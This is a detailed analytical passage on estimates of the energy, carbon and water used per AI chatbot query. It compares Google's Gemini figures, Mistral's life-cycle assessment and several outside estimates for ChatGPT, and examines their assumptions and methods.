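Google also gives no total number of prompts, which Crownhart identifies as a major open question. The total and the mean energy per prompt would be enough to calculate the app's electricity use. If the app handled a billion prompts a day at a mean of 0.24 Wh, it would use 88 GWh a year, or 0.2% of Alphabet's energy consumption. If the mean were 0.64 Wh, as in the example with three models, it would use 234 GWh. The billion prompts and the 0.64 Wh mean are hypothetical, since Google has published neither a total nor a mean.

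Joshi argues that Google could easily have supplied the range, the mean or even the whole dataset, and suspects that it left out video because the results would look bad. His suspicion is hard to test, but he is right about the mean, which Google could calculate with one division because it already has the energy and number of prompts for every model. Elsworth and colleagues defend the median by arguing that a few extreme prompts can distort the mean. Mytton agrees, though he would also like to see the 90th and 99th percentiles. This is a good argument for publishing the median, but it doesn't explain why Google can't publish the mean as well.

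Google's use of a median also complicates its claim that its results are one or two orders of magnitude below many earlier ones. Ren and de Vries-Gao told Calma that the earlier work used averages, so Google is comparing a median with averages. Elsworth and colleagues offer three other explanations: they measured real traffic, the open models in earlier tests were probably less efficient, and a busy service can batch more prompts. Tests by Caravaca and colleagues strongly support the batching explanation. Both sides can be right, because batching explains a large gap with unbatched tests and the median could widen it.

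Google has answered few of these objections. Its spokesperson Mara Harris told Calma that the company was open to submitting the paper for peer review, but it declined to respond to the other questions on the record. Dean told Crownhart that people shouldn't have major concerns about Gemini's energy or water use, because a prompt is comparable to everyday things they do without thinking. The evidence supports him for short text questions. Sasha Luccioni of the AI Energy Score project welcomed the release but said that it can't replace standardised comparisons between models, which her project aims to provide.

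Vahdat and Dean acknowledge in a footnote that no outside body has checked the measurement. Ernst & Young reviewed Alphabet's energy and emissions totals for 2025, but the review didn't cover energy per prompt. It also provided only "limited assurance", which involves much less checking than a full examination.

### No newer figure

Google had apparently not updated its 0.24 Wh figure by December 2026. Vahdat and colleagues repeated it in April 2026. *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, on Google's sustainability website, still cited the fall between May 2024 and May 2025 after the company released its 2026 environmental report, and the report's highlights include no figure per prompt. TechRadar returned to the subject in November 2026 and still discussed the five drops of water from the original study (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about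 five drops*).

No rival appears to have published a comparable measurement. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, October 2026) reviewed how much energy a chatbot answer uses, relying on Google's figure, Altman's 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT and an outside estimate by Epoch AI. Altman has never explained what his number covers, and Epoch AI has no access to OpenAI's machines.

Google cautions that its figure of 0.24 Wh may change with new models and user habits, and does not indicate future performance. The same statistic changed by a factor of 33 in the year before May 2025, so the 0.24 Wh figure is weak evidence of how much energy a Gemini prompt uses at the end of 2026.

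## Mistral's life-cycle assessment: carbon and water

A month before Google's study appeared, the French company Mistral AI published a much wider assessment of its own model. Mistral reported 1.14 g of CO₂ equivalent and 45 mL of water for one 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat. Google reported 0.03 g and 0.26 mL for a median Gemini prompt.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents a life-cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal. Mistral worked on the assessment with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Besides emissions and water, it covers the depletion of metals and minerals, expressed as an equivalent weight of antimony,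 a scarce metal.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) posted the text of Mistral's infographic, which gives each stage's share of the impacts:

| Stage | Emissions | Water | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data and designing the model | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| Building the data centre | <1% | <1% | 1.5% |
| Making, shipping and scrapping servers | 11% | 5% | 61% |
| Running servers for training and inference | 85.5% | 91% | 29% |
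| Network traffic | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| Users' devices | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| Effects of what people do with the model | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

### Training or use?

Mistral's totals are 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kg of antimony equivalent. Mistral calls them the footprint of training, but also describes them as the footprint as of January 2025, "after 18 months of usage". Large 2 cannot have been in use for 18 months by then, because Mistral AI's list of posts gives its release date as 24 July 2024. Even the company's first model came out only 16 months before January 2025, in September 2023.

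Willison found it frustrating that the infographic combines training and inference in one number. Mistral recommends that companies calculate the ratio of inference to total life-cycle impacts, which would separate the two, but it considers publishing the ratio optional and did not publish its own.

The published numbers allow a rough upper limit on the share of emissions from answers like this one, even if the totals include use. Each answer uses 0.16 mg of antimony equivalent, so the total of 660 kg would cover at most 4.1 billion answers. At 1.14 g each, those answers would emit about 4,700 tonnes, or 23% of total emissions. This limit assumes that Mistral calculated the totals and the per-answer figures in the same way.

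### What one answer includes

The 1.14 g includes a share of the hardware. Mistral states that its figures cover upstream impacts such as server manufacturing, and that the per-answer figures leave out users' devices. It doesn't state whether they include any training. They probably don't, because Mistral calls them "marginal" impacts, meaning those of one more answer, and recommends reporting training separately. (Strictly, one more answer doesn't cause anyone to build a server either, so the hardware share is an average.)

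The usual way to assign embodied emissions to a task is

embodied emissions of a task = manufacturing emissions × time used ÷ service life

The French telecoms regulator Arcep (2026) cites an estimate of 150 kg of CO₂ equivalent for making one Nvidia A100 GPU. Spread over an assumed five years of continuous service, that is 3.4 g per hour. If the card draws an assumed average of 300 watts, its electricity causes 120 g per hour on a grid that emits 400 g/kWh, and manufacturing makes up about 3% of the total. At 50 g/kWh, the electricity causes only 15 g per hour and manufacturing's share rises to 19%. If the card is busy only half the time, the manufacturing emissions per useful hour double. The rest of the server would add more emissions.

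According to Arcep, ADEME found in 2026 that using AI chips causes 70 to 90% of their life-cycle carbon emissions, which is consistent with Mistral's figure of 11% for hardware. But Mistral had to approximate the impact of its GPUs because nobody had made a reliable inventory of their materials and manufacturing. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) calls on Nvidia and its suppliers to release better data.

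### Why the energy can't be recovered

Mistral published no energy figure. Working backwards from the carbon would require two numbers that it also left out, the share of the 1.14 g that comes from electricity and the carbon intensity of the grid:

energy = emissions from electricity ÷ carbon intensity

If all 1.14 g came from electricity, a grid at 50 g/kWh would imply about 23 Wh, and one at 400 g/kWh about 2.9 Wh. Both intensities are realistic. Arcep reports 2024 averages of 80 g/kWh in Finland, 352 in Ireland and 581 in Poland. Grid intensity also changes how much a given request emits. *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), a press release from the Swedish provider Berget AI, estimates that a typical request to the open model Kimi K3 emits 0.4 g in Sweden and 3.2 g in Texas on identical hardware.

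Even the low estimate is surprisingly high. In the batched test by Caravaca and colleagues, a 300-token answer from Llama 3 70B took 0.084 Wh of GPU energy. Scaling that up to 123 billion parameters and 400 tokens, then doubling it for the rest of the data centre, gives roughly 0.4 Wh. For that electricity to account for all 1.14 g, the grid would have to emit nearly 2,900 g/kWh, about five times as much as Poland's. Probably either Mistral's servers were much less busy than the test machines, or much of the 1.14 g comes from something other than the electricity used for answering.

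Scaling by model size gives only a rough estimate. Mistral found that impacts are roughly proportional to size when models write the same number of tokens. PEReN's *Etude IA & Environnement*, a technical report by the French government's centre for digital regulation, tested 23 open models with 3 to 123 billion parameters. The model that used the most GPU energy used only four to five times as much as the one that used the least. Size was still the most important factor, but mixture-of-experts models used 45% less energy than dense models of the same total size. PEReN compared energy per question rather than per token, so its results don't directly contradict Mistral's.

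Mistral promised to update its assessment, but its list of posts included no update as of 24 August 2026. The common standard it hoped for hadn't been established either. In *IA generative, comment quantifier les impacts ?* (2026), a July press release, ADEME was still asking public authorities to support a shared method and complained that the main AI companies disclose too little.

### Where the water goes

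AI uses water in three places. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many data centres get rid of it by evaporating water. Power stations also evaporate water to generate the electricity, and chip factories need very pure water to make the hardware. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, give a formula for all three:

water = server energy × (on-site intensity + PUE × off-site intensity) + share of manufacturing water

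On-site water intensity, also called water usage effectiveness (WUE), is the cooling water used per kWh of computing. Off-site water intensity is the water power stations use per kWh of electricity. At one litre per kWh, one watt-hour uses one millilitre of water.

Elsworth and colleagues at Google use only the on-site part. They subtract the data centre's overhead from the 0.24 Wh, because WUE applies to computing energy, and multiply by Google's annual average of 1.15 L/kWh:

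(0.24 − 0.02) Wh × 1.15 L/kWh = 0.25 mL

The published 0.26 mL differs only because of rounding.

Li and colleagues estimated how much water GPT-3 uses to write a medium-length answer of 150 to 300 words in Microsoft's data centres. They assumed 4 Wh of server energy per answer, based on OpenAI's statement that GPT-3 needs about 0.4 kWh to write 100 pages. For an average Microsoft data centre in the US, cooling takes 2.2 mL (4 Wh × 0.55 L/kWh) and generating the electricity takes 14.7 mL (4 Wh × 1.17 × 3.142 L/kWh). The total ranges from 7 mL in Ireland to 48 mL in Washington state. This estimate is the source of the popular claim that 10 to 50 answers use a 500 mL bottle of water.

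| Water per answer | Google, median Gemini prompt | Li and colleagues, GPT-3, US average | Mistral, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.24 Wh, measured | 4 Wh, assumed | Not published |
| Cooling | 0.26 mL | 2.2 mL | Included |
| Power generation | Left out | 14.7 mL | Included |
| Manufacturing | Left out | Left out | Included |
| Total | 0.26 mL | 16.9 mL | 45 mL |

Elsworth and colleagues describe Google's figure of 0.26 mL of water as orders of magnitude below the earlier estimates of 45 and 50 mL. But Google's figure covers only cooling water, while the earlier estimates also include water used in power generation. Li and colleagues' US average is about 8 times Google's figure for cooling alone, and about 65 times when power generation is included.

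If Google included the water used to generate electricity, at the same US average of 3.14 L/kWh, its estimate would rise to about 1.0 mL per prompt, four times the published amount but still far below 16.9 mL. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from Li and colleagues' energy assumption of 4 Wh. They call it conservative and cite 10 Wh for the smaller Llama 3 70B with limits on response time. But the batched tests described earlier found between 0.02 and 0.28 Wh for models of that size, though most counted only the GPUs. The 4 Wh may have been reasonable for GPT-3, but the bottle-of-water estimate is a poor guide to how much water a busy chatbot uses for a short answer today.

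Manufacturing probably explains little of Mistral's 45 mL. Servers account for 5% of the water in the whole assessment, which would be about 2 mL per answer if the same share applied. Even that is nine times Google's entire figure. The rest can't be split between cooling and power generation. The energy per answer can't be calculated from the water figure either, because 45 mL would correspond to anything from 4 to 25 Wh at the water intensities that Li and colleagues list for 17 Microsoft locations.

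### Withdrawal and consumption

Some of the disagreement over AI's water use arises because "use" can mean either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, aquifer or public supply. Consumption is the part that doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. A cooling tower evaporates some of its water and recirculates the rest, but salts build up, so after a few cycles the operator has to discharge the remaining water and replace it. At Google's data centres, consumption is 80% of withdrawal.

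The difference is much greater at power stations, many of which take in large volumes of water for cooling and return most of it. Li and colleagues put the US average at 43.8 L/kWh withdrawn and 3.1 L/kWh consumed. For Google's 0.24 Wh prompt, those averages would give:

| | Consumed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling at the data centre | 0.26 mL | 0.33 mL |
| Power stations, at the US average | 0.75 mL | 10.5 mL |
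| Both | 1.0 mL | 10.8 mL |

So the same prompt can have a water figure of 0.26 or 10.8 mL, and both can be correct. Global projections have the same problem. Li and colleagues expect AI to withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 but consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) repeats the larger range as AI's "water footprint", a term Li and colleagues use for consumption unless they specify otherwise.

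### Should operators count water they don't control?

Li and colleagues argue that companies should routinely report the water used to generate the electricity they buy, just as they report the carbon emissions from it. Their best argument is that an operator can reduce water use on site by increasing it at power stations. Dry coolers evaporate no water on site, but they usually need more electricity. In Li and colleagues' data, Microsoft's planned data centres in India use no cooling water, yet a GPT-3 answer there would take 19.7 mL of water, more than the US average. Google's method would give zero. Meta already reports off-site water, which came to 3.7 L/kWh in 2023.

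Elsworth and colleagues limit their measurement to activities under Google's operational control, meaning those Google can change. A practical argument for this limit is that an operator can meter its cooling water but has to rely on estimates for off-site water, and these differ a lot. Li and colleagues use 3.14 L/kWh for average US consumption, while a US data-centre energy report they cite uses 4.35. Hydropower adds to the problem because someone has to decide how much of the water passing through or evaporating from a reservoir to attribute to electricity. Including hydropower raises one estimate of US withdrawals from 43.8 to 386 L/kWh.

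The control argument seems inconsistent with Google's carbon figure, which includes emissions from power stations that Google doesn't run. Google also chooses where to build and which electricity to buy, so it has some influence over off-site water use. The uncertainty is a good reason to report on-site and off-site water separately, as Li and colleagues do, but not to leave either out.

Carbon emissions can't be used to estimate water use, because a low-carbon grid may still use a lot of water. Over five days in April 2022, the carbon and water intensities of Virginia's electricity had a correlation of only 0.06. Running AI jobs at midday can use solar power, but it can also mean cooling the servers when the weather is hottest and evaporation is highest.

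### Averages and local shortages

A litre of water matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. According to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, the West and Southwest hold roughly 20% of US servers but account for about 70% of the industry's water footprint when each litre is weighted by local scarcity. Their scarcity-weighted footprint per server is about nine times that of the rest of the country, a difference that a national average in litres does not show.

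Google's 1.15 L/kWh is an average over a whole year and all the data centres that support its language models, which deliberately smooths out differences between sites and seasons. Elsworth and colleagues say that new data centres in places with high water stress will use air cooling in normal operation, so water intensity there should fall towards zero, but nobody can check this from the average. The average also doesn't show how much water one site takes during a heatwave, when evaporative cooling needs the most and local water may be scarcest. Adding off-site water to the total doesn't help, because the power station may draw on a different river.

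The Netherlands had such a case in 2022. Li and colleagues list Microsoft's annual average there as only 0.05 L/kWh, a tenth of the company's US average. But according to Arcep, during that summer's extreme drought a Dutch newspaper revealed that one Microsoft data centre had used 84 million litres of water, when the company had estimated 12 to 20 million.

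## ChatGPT: estimates made from outside the company

Nobody outside OpenAI can meter ChatGPT. To estimate the energy of a query, outsiders have to work out how much of a chip's time it takes up and how much power the chip draws, along with its share of the server and the building:

energy per query = chip time per query × power per chip, with overhead

The hard part is estimating how much chip time an answer took. A chip serves many users at once, so the user's waiting time is a poor measure of it.

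### From 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh

For about two years, the usual figure for a ChatGPT query was 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. (The 0.3 Wh figure for a search dates from 2009 and is probably too high today.) The 3 Wh figure comes from a 2023 article by Alex de Vries-Gao, who started from an estimate of ChatGPT's computing needs by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) reconstructs his assumptions and repeats the calculation for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model.

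Writing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for every active parameter. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters, which it considered a high guess, and an answer of 500 tokens:

500 × 2 × 100 billion = 100 trillion operations

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second, so at full speed the answer would take 0.1 seconds. Chips run far below full speed when they write text, and Epoch AI assumed 10%, which makes it one second. With its share of the server and building, an H100 can draw up to about 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI assumed an average of 70% of that:

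1 s × 1,050 W = 1,050 J = 0.29 Wh

| | De Vries-Gao, 2023 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5, 175 billion parameters | GPT-4o, 100 billion active parameters |
| Chip | A100 | H100 |
| Prompt | 4,000 tokens | Short, not counted |
| Answer | 2,000 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Power per chip | 800 W | 1,050 W |
| Chip time per query | About 13 s | About 1 s |
| Energy per query | 2.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh |

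Dividing 2.9 Wh by 800 watts gives the 13 seconds. The newer estimate assumes more power per chip, so the reduction comes entirely from less chip time. Epoch AI considers the length of the answer the most important change. An answer of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, but the average in one large collection of chatbot conversations was under 270 tokens, so even 500 tokens is on the high side.

The assumption about how close the chips run to their peak speed moved in the opposite direction. If every token takes the same number of operations, de Vries-Gao's query needs 21 times as many as Epoch AI's. An A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, would need almost 7 seconds to perform them at full speed, so a time of 13 seconds implies that the chips ran at about half their peak speed. If chips ran at that share of their peak for Epoch AI's query, it would use only about 0.06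 Wh.

Epoch AI supports its 10% utilization figure with market prices. If H100s ran at full speed, the computing for a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B would cost 22 cents, but providers charged $3.50 on average. If the providers made no profit, they were using 6% of the chips' 8-bit speed, or about 13% of the 16-bit speed used in the ChatGPT calculation. Any profit would mean that the chips ran faster and used less energy per token. This evidence is indirect, but it makes 10% a reasonable guess for early 2025.

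Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh applies to a short typed question. With other plausible assumptions, the estimate ranges from about 0.1 to 4 Wh. Long prompts can raise it to 2.5 Wh for 10,000 tokens and almost 40 Wh for 100,000.

### Altman's 0.34 Wh

In June 2025, four months after Epoch AI's estimate, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. He gave no query length, hardware or mix of models. Oviedo and colleagues point out that OpenAI may have measured the figure or estimated it. The figure may or may not include idle machines, cooling, images and answers that use reasoning.

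The meaning of "average" also matters, because total energy use can be calculated from a mean but not from a median or the energy of some typical query. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025. If 0.34 Wh is the mean over all of them, they used 0.85 GWh a day, equivalent to a constant 35 MW.

### Estimating energy from response speed

An outsider can time the answers of a commercial model. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, used this to estimate the energy of 30 models, with speeds published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

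energy = (answer tokens ÷ tokens per second + time to first token) × power per request × PUE

Unlike the speeds, the power draw is assumed rather than measured. Since OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's size, the team classed it as a large model that needs all eight GPUs of an Nvidia server with a maximum draw of 10.2 kW. They assumed that the GPUs draw 45 to 60% of their maximum power, that the rest of the server draws half of its maximum, and that eight requests share the machine. With a PUE of 1.12, this gives about 0.73 kW per request, or 0.2 Wh per second of response time. By this estimate, a 300-token answer from GPT-4o takes about two seconds and uses 0.42 Wh.

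The batch size of eight affects the result more than any other assumption. Jegham and colleagues chose it as a midpoint between 4 and 16, arguing that larger batches would make responses too slow. Going from 4 to 8 cuts the estimate by about 45%, and going from 8 to 16 cuts it by another 43%. With batch sizes from 4 to 16, GPT-4o's short answer could have used from 0.76 down to 0.24 Wh.

Assuming a fixed batch size can also reverse the comparison between services. If one service saves energy by using larger batches, the formula gives it a higher energy estimate because it accounts for the longer wait but not the larger batches.

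Meta's open-weight models Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same size and layout, and the team assumed the same hardware for all three, but it estimated 0.64, 1.10 and 0.25 Wh for a 300-token answer. The models should need practically the same energy per token on the same server, so the more than fourfold range probably reflects how fast the hosts served them. For Llama 3.1 405B, the team estimated 1.99 Wh, while the ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 0.21 Wh of GPU energy for a slightly longer answer. Scaling the measurement up by Google's ratio of 1.72 to include the rest of the data centre gives 0.36 Wh, less than a fifth of the estimate. The commercial host may have run its servers less efficiently than the benchmark did, but response speed alone isn't enough to establish that.

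Jegham and colleagues also used speed to guess which chips OpenAI runs. GPT-4o mini generated answers 60% more slowly than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own service and 27% more slowly on Microsoft's cloud. They concluded that OpenAI ran the smaller model on older A100 chips, so their estimate for its short answers is 0.42 Wh, the same as for GPT-4o. A statistical test supported the conclusion for longer answers, but it compared energy figures calculated from the speeds, so it can show that the two services differ but not why. OpenAI's service might equally have been slower because the company put more users on each server.

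### Up to 40 Wh for GPT-5

In August 2025, news reports gave a much higher estimate for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, of 18.35 Wh on average and up to 40 Wh for an answer of about 1,000 tokens. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher*, citing The Guardian, attributes the estimate to the University of Rhode Island's AI lab, which also produced *How Hungry is AI?*.

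The lab again multiplied the response time by an assumed power draw. If it kept its earlier settings for large models, 18.35 Wh corresponds to a response time of about 90 seconds, and 40 Wh to one of more than three minutes. These times are plausible for a model that writes a long chain of hidden reasoning before it answers, but too long for a quick reply to a simple question.

The estimate also depends heavily on the batch size. If 64 requests shared the server instead of eight, and the GPUs drew 80% of their maximum power, the same response times would give about 3 Wh on average and 6.5 Wh at most. These figures are no better founded than the published estimate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company could serve 64 users at that speed, but they show that very different energy estimates can fit the same response times.

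Tom's Hardware warns that the figures would be wrong if OpenAI uses Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips. The error would come mainly from differences in power draw and in how many requests a larger, newer server can handle at once. The chips' speed matters less because the measured response time would already reflect it.

Other figures from the lab suggest that its results are unstable. *How Hungry is AI?* estimated that a 1,000-token answer used 29.0 Wh with DeepSeek R1 and 21.4 Wh with OpenAI's o3. In the GPT-5 comparison, R1 used less than o3, at 20.9 Wh against 25.35 Wh. The headline's claim of an eightfold increase is based on the comparison's figure of 2.12 Wh for "GPT-4", but *How Hungry is AI?* gives 6.5 Wh for GPT-4 and 1.2 Wh for GPT-4o. GPT-5 uses 3, 9 or 15 times as much, depending on which figure is the baseline.

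News reports then multiplied the 18 Wh average by ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily requests to get 45 GWh a day, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. That total is only right if every request uses as much energy as the lab's test answers. It is almost certainly far too high, because GPT-5 routes easy questions to faster modes. The 18 Wh figure is harder to rule out as an estimate for a single long reasoning answer.

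### Microsoft's model

Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft avoid the problem of response speed in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, which appeared in the journal Joule in 2026. They use the total output of a full server, in tokens per second across all its users, so they don't need to guess the batch size:

E = (PUE ÷ 3.6) × (P × L ÷ TPS) × (1 ÷ α)

Here P is the server's power in kilowatts, L is the length of the answer in tokens, and TPS is the server's total tokens per second. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. The factor α stands for future efficiency gains and is 1 in the baseline.

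For Llama 3.1 405B, one Nvidia benchmark gives 3,662 tokens per second on eight H100s. If the server draws 7.14 kW (70% of its maximum) and the PUE is 1.2, a 300-token answer uses

(1.2 ÷ 3.6) × (7.14 × 300 ÷ 3,662) = 0.20 Wh

Another published test of the same model, with the same number and type of GPUs and the same text lengths, reached only 2,050 tokens per second. At that speed, the answer uses 0.35 Wh. Throughput is much easier to check than a guess about OpenAI's batch size, but it evidently still depends heavily on the serving software.

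Instead of choosing one value for each quantity, the team drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges:

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Server power | Centred on 70% of maximum, mostly between 40 and 90% |
| PUE | Mostly between 1.05 and 1.40 |
| Prompt | 500 tokens |
| Standard answer | Median 300 tokens, middle half 129 to 618 |
| Long answer | Median 5,000 tokens, middle half 2,040 to 9,717 |
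| Throughput | Fitted to published benchmarks of full H100 servers |

The estimate for systems like ChatGPT combines results for three open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek R1 and Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra. The median standard query used 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of queries used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For queries with long answers, such as those from reasoning models, the median was 3.91 Wh, and the middle half used between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh.

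The estimate for long answers is probably too low for answers of that length. The benchmarks stop at about 4,000 output tokens, and Oviedo and colleagues assume throughput stays at its highest level beyond that, although they acknowledge it usually falls as the cache grows. They also let power and throughput vary independently. When they linked the two, so that a busier server draws more power, the median estimate rose by 3% for standard queries and 20% for long ones.

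The model largely doesn't cover prompts much longer than 500 tokens. When the team raised the prompt length to 5,000 tokens, the standard queries split into two groups, because reading the prompt outweighed writing the answer when the answer was short.

### From one query to a billion

Multiplying 0.31 Wh by a billion queries gives 0.31 GWh. Oviedo and colleagues instead estimate that serving a billion standard queries a day takes 0.73 GWh, more than twice as much.

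Most of the difference arises because 0.31 Wh is a median. The team assumed that answer lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which many answers are short and a few are very long. The mean of such a distribution is 1.44 times its median, so a median of 300 tokens implies a mean of about 433. Differences between the three models and in server power stretch the upper end further. The team doesn't state the mean energy per query, but it follows from the published total:

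0.73 Wh ÷ 1.31 = 0.56 Wh

The 1.31 is an allowance for things that the calculation for one busy server leaves out:

| | Factor | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|
| Median query | | 0.31 Wh |
| Mean query | 1.8 | 0.56 Wh |
| With uneven demand | 1.08 | 0.60 Wh |
| With networking | 1.10 | 0.66 Wh |
| With spare servers | 1.10 | 0.73 Wh |

The factor for uneven demand is based on traffic varying between 50 and 100% of capacity over the day. At the average load of 75%, a server uses 81% of its maximum energy, because it draws 2.7 kW even when idle. Dividing 0.81 by 0.75 gives a factor of 1.08. If traffic fell to 10% at night, the factor would be about 1.2. The allowance for networking is the 8% share in Nvidia's reference design, rounded up, and the allowance for spare servers is close to the share Google reported for its idle machines.

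Epoch AI multiplied its estimate of 0.3 Wh per message by a billion messages a day, which gives an average draw of 12.5 MW. By comparison, 0.73 GWh a day is about 30 MW. Multiplying is more defensible for Epoch AI's figure than for a median, because Epoch AI assumed 500 tokens per answer, more than the mean in Microsoft's model. But the result doesn't account for spare servers or uneven demand.

Long answers affect the total much more. If 10% of the billion queries get long answers, the daily total rises from 0.73 to 1.7 GWh. This implies that a long answer uses about 8 Wh on average, twice its median, and that these queries account for about three fifths of the energy.

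### Borrowing measurements from open models

Microsoft's model uses a few open models to represent all large commercial ones. Estimating a figure for a particular commercial model requires a closer match or a general rule.

The simplest method applies one energy factor to every model. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) uses 2 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, a value from the literature, for GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models. The resulting estimate is 1.6 Wh per query for all three, although their average response times range from 17 to 51 seconds. This estimate can give a rough idea of scale, but it can't show which model uses the least energy.

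EcoLogits, an open-source tool by Samuel Rincé and Adrien Banse, estimates the energy used by a request. According to *The Real Cost of Context* (Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues, 2026), it calculates GPU energy from the number of output tokens, the number of active parameters in the model (a guess for commercial models) and an assumed batch size, based on ML.ENERGY's measurements. It then adds energy for the rest of the server, using the duration of the request and the hardware that a model of that size should need, and applies a factor for the data centre.

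EcoLogits doesn't account for prompt length when estimating GPU energy. To find out how much this matters, Krupp and colleagues ran Mistral Small, an open-weight model with 6 billion active parameters, on two H200s with prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens. By their fitted formula, when the GPUs handle one request at a time, a 500-token answer takes about 0.45 Wh of GPU energy with a 10,000-token prompt and 5.9 Wh with a 200,000-token prompt. A method that counts only output tokens gives the same estimate for both, though the omission hardly matters for a short typed question.

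The same team tried to work out how Mistral serves this model by timing its commercial service and comparing the speed with 15 configurations of their own. The closest match was two H200s handling one request at a time, but a commercial service is unlikely to run that way. More GPUs or faster software could produce the same speed with many users on each server, and Krupp and colleagues accept that similar speeds can come from different hardware and power draws.

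An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers shows the problem on known hardware. In *This Is Taking Too Long*, Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two versions of the H100. The version with the lower power limit took 10% longer to finish the test but used 15% less energy. The researchers still consider time per token a reasonable proxy for energy use, and it may be for small models on a single GPU, but it's much weaker evidence for a model spread over an unknown number of GPUs.

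Formulas of this kind have errors even when the model is known. Johnson (2026), in *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, estimated energy from token counts and model size. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimates differed from energy readings by about 40% on average.

CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range) is a more ambitious attempt from 2026. According to Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, the group first measured open models on known hardware in more than 2,400 test runs, with over 425 million tokens. It then matches each commercial model to the open models with the most similar observed performance, and estimates the commercial model's energy per token from the open models' measured power curves. The results also include host servers, idle capacity, cooling and embodied emissions.

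This method improves on a single factor because it uses measured power figures and produces a range. But the match still depends on what an outsider can observe. If two services reach the same speed with different batch sizes, an outsider can't tell from speed alone which uses less energy.

CLEER also assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so its comparisons don't account for how much each model tends to write. Its default settings are cautious: Sustainable AI Group assumes a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from on-site gas generators at 640 g of CO₂ equivalent per kWh, while Jegham and colleagues use 1.12 and 353 g for OpenAI's models. The same server energy would cause 2.3 times as many emissions under CLEER's defaults as under Jegham and colleagues' figures, though users can change both settings.

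### How much the agreement proves

The figures from Epoch AI (0.3 Wh), Altman (0.34 Wh), Jegham and colleagues (0.42 Wh) and Microsoft (0.31 Wh) are close, and Google's figure for Gemini (0.24 Wh) is not much lower. Oviedo and colleagues cite this agreement as support for their model. In slides on *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham and colleagues likewise list Altman's figure as "industry validation" of their own.

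The estimates agree much less once the length of the answer is taken into account:

| | Answer | Energy per query | Energy per 1,000 answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 500 tokens | 0.30 Wh | 0.6 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 300 tokens (median) | 0.31 Wh | About 1.0 Wh |
| Jegham and colleagues | 300 tokens | 0.42 Wh | 1.4 Wh |
| Altman | Not stated | 0.34 Wh | Unknown |

The highest estimate of energy per token is 2.3 times the lowest. Epoch AI's estimate of energy per query is almost the same as that of Oviedo and colleagues, partly because Epoch AI assumes a longer answer. Microsoft's range is also wide, so any estimate between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh would agree with it.

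The estimates also share assumptions. All three teams assume H100-class servers, and two of them, Epoch AI and Oviedo and colleagues, also assume the servers run at about 70% of maximum power. Oviedo and colleagues justify their choice of models above 200 billion parameters partly with Epoch AI's guesses about the size of GPT-4o and its rivals. If GPT-4o was much smaller than that, both estimates are too high.

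Altman's figure gives Epoch AI's estimate some independent support, because Epoch AI published first and couldn't have adjusted its estimate to match. But if Altman's figure is itself an estimate, it may rest on similar assumptions. The slides describe his figure as the energy of a GPT-4o query, although he gave it for the average ChatGPT query, whatever the model.

The slides' second validation is weaker. They compare an estimate of 1.09 g of CO₂ equivalent for an answer from Mistral Large 2 with Mistral's own figure of 1.14 g, but Mistral's figure includes a share of the emissions from making the servers, which the method in *How Hungry is AI?* leaves out. Two matches with company figures are also not enough to establish that the method works, because its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was more than five times the scaled-up measurement.

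OpenAI, Google and Microsoft benefit commercially if users believe that a query needs little energy. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and employs all of Oviedo's team. This commercial interest is not evidence of an error, and Oviedo's team used public benchmarks that anyone can check. It does matter for Altman's figure, because readers have no way to verify it.

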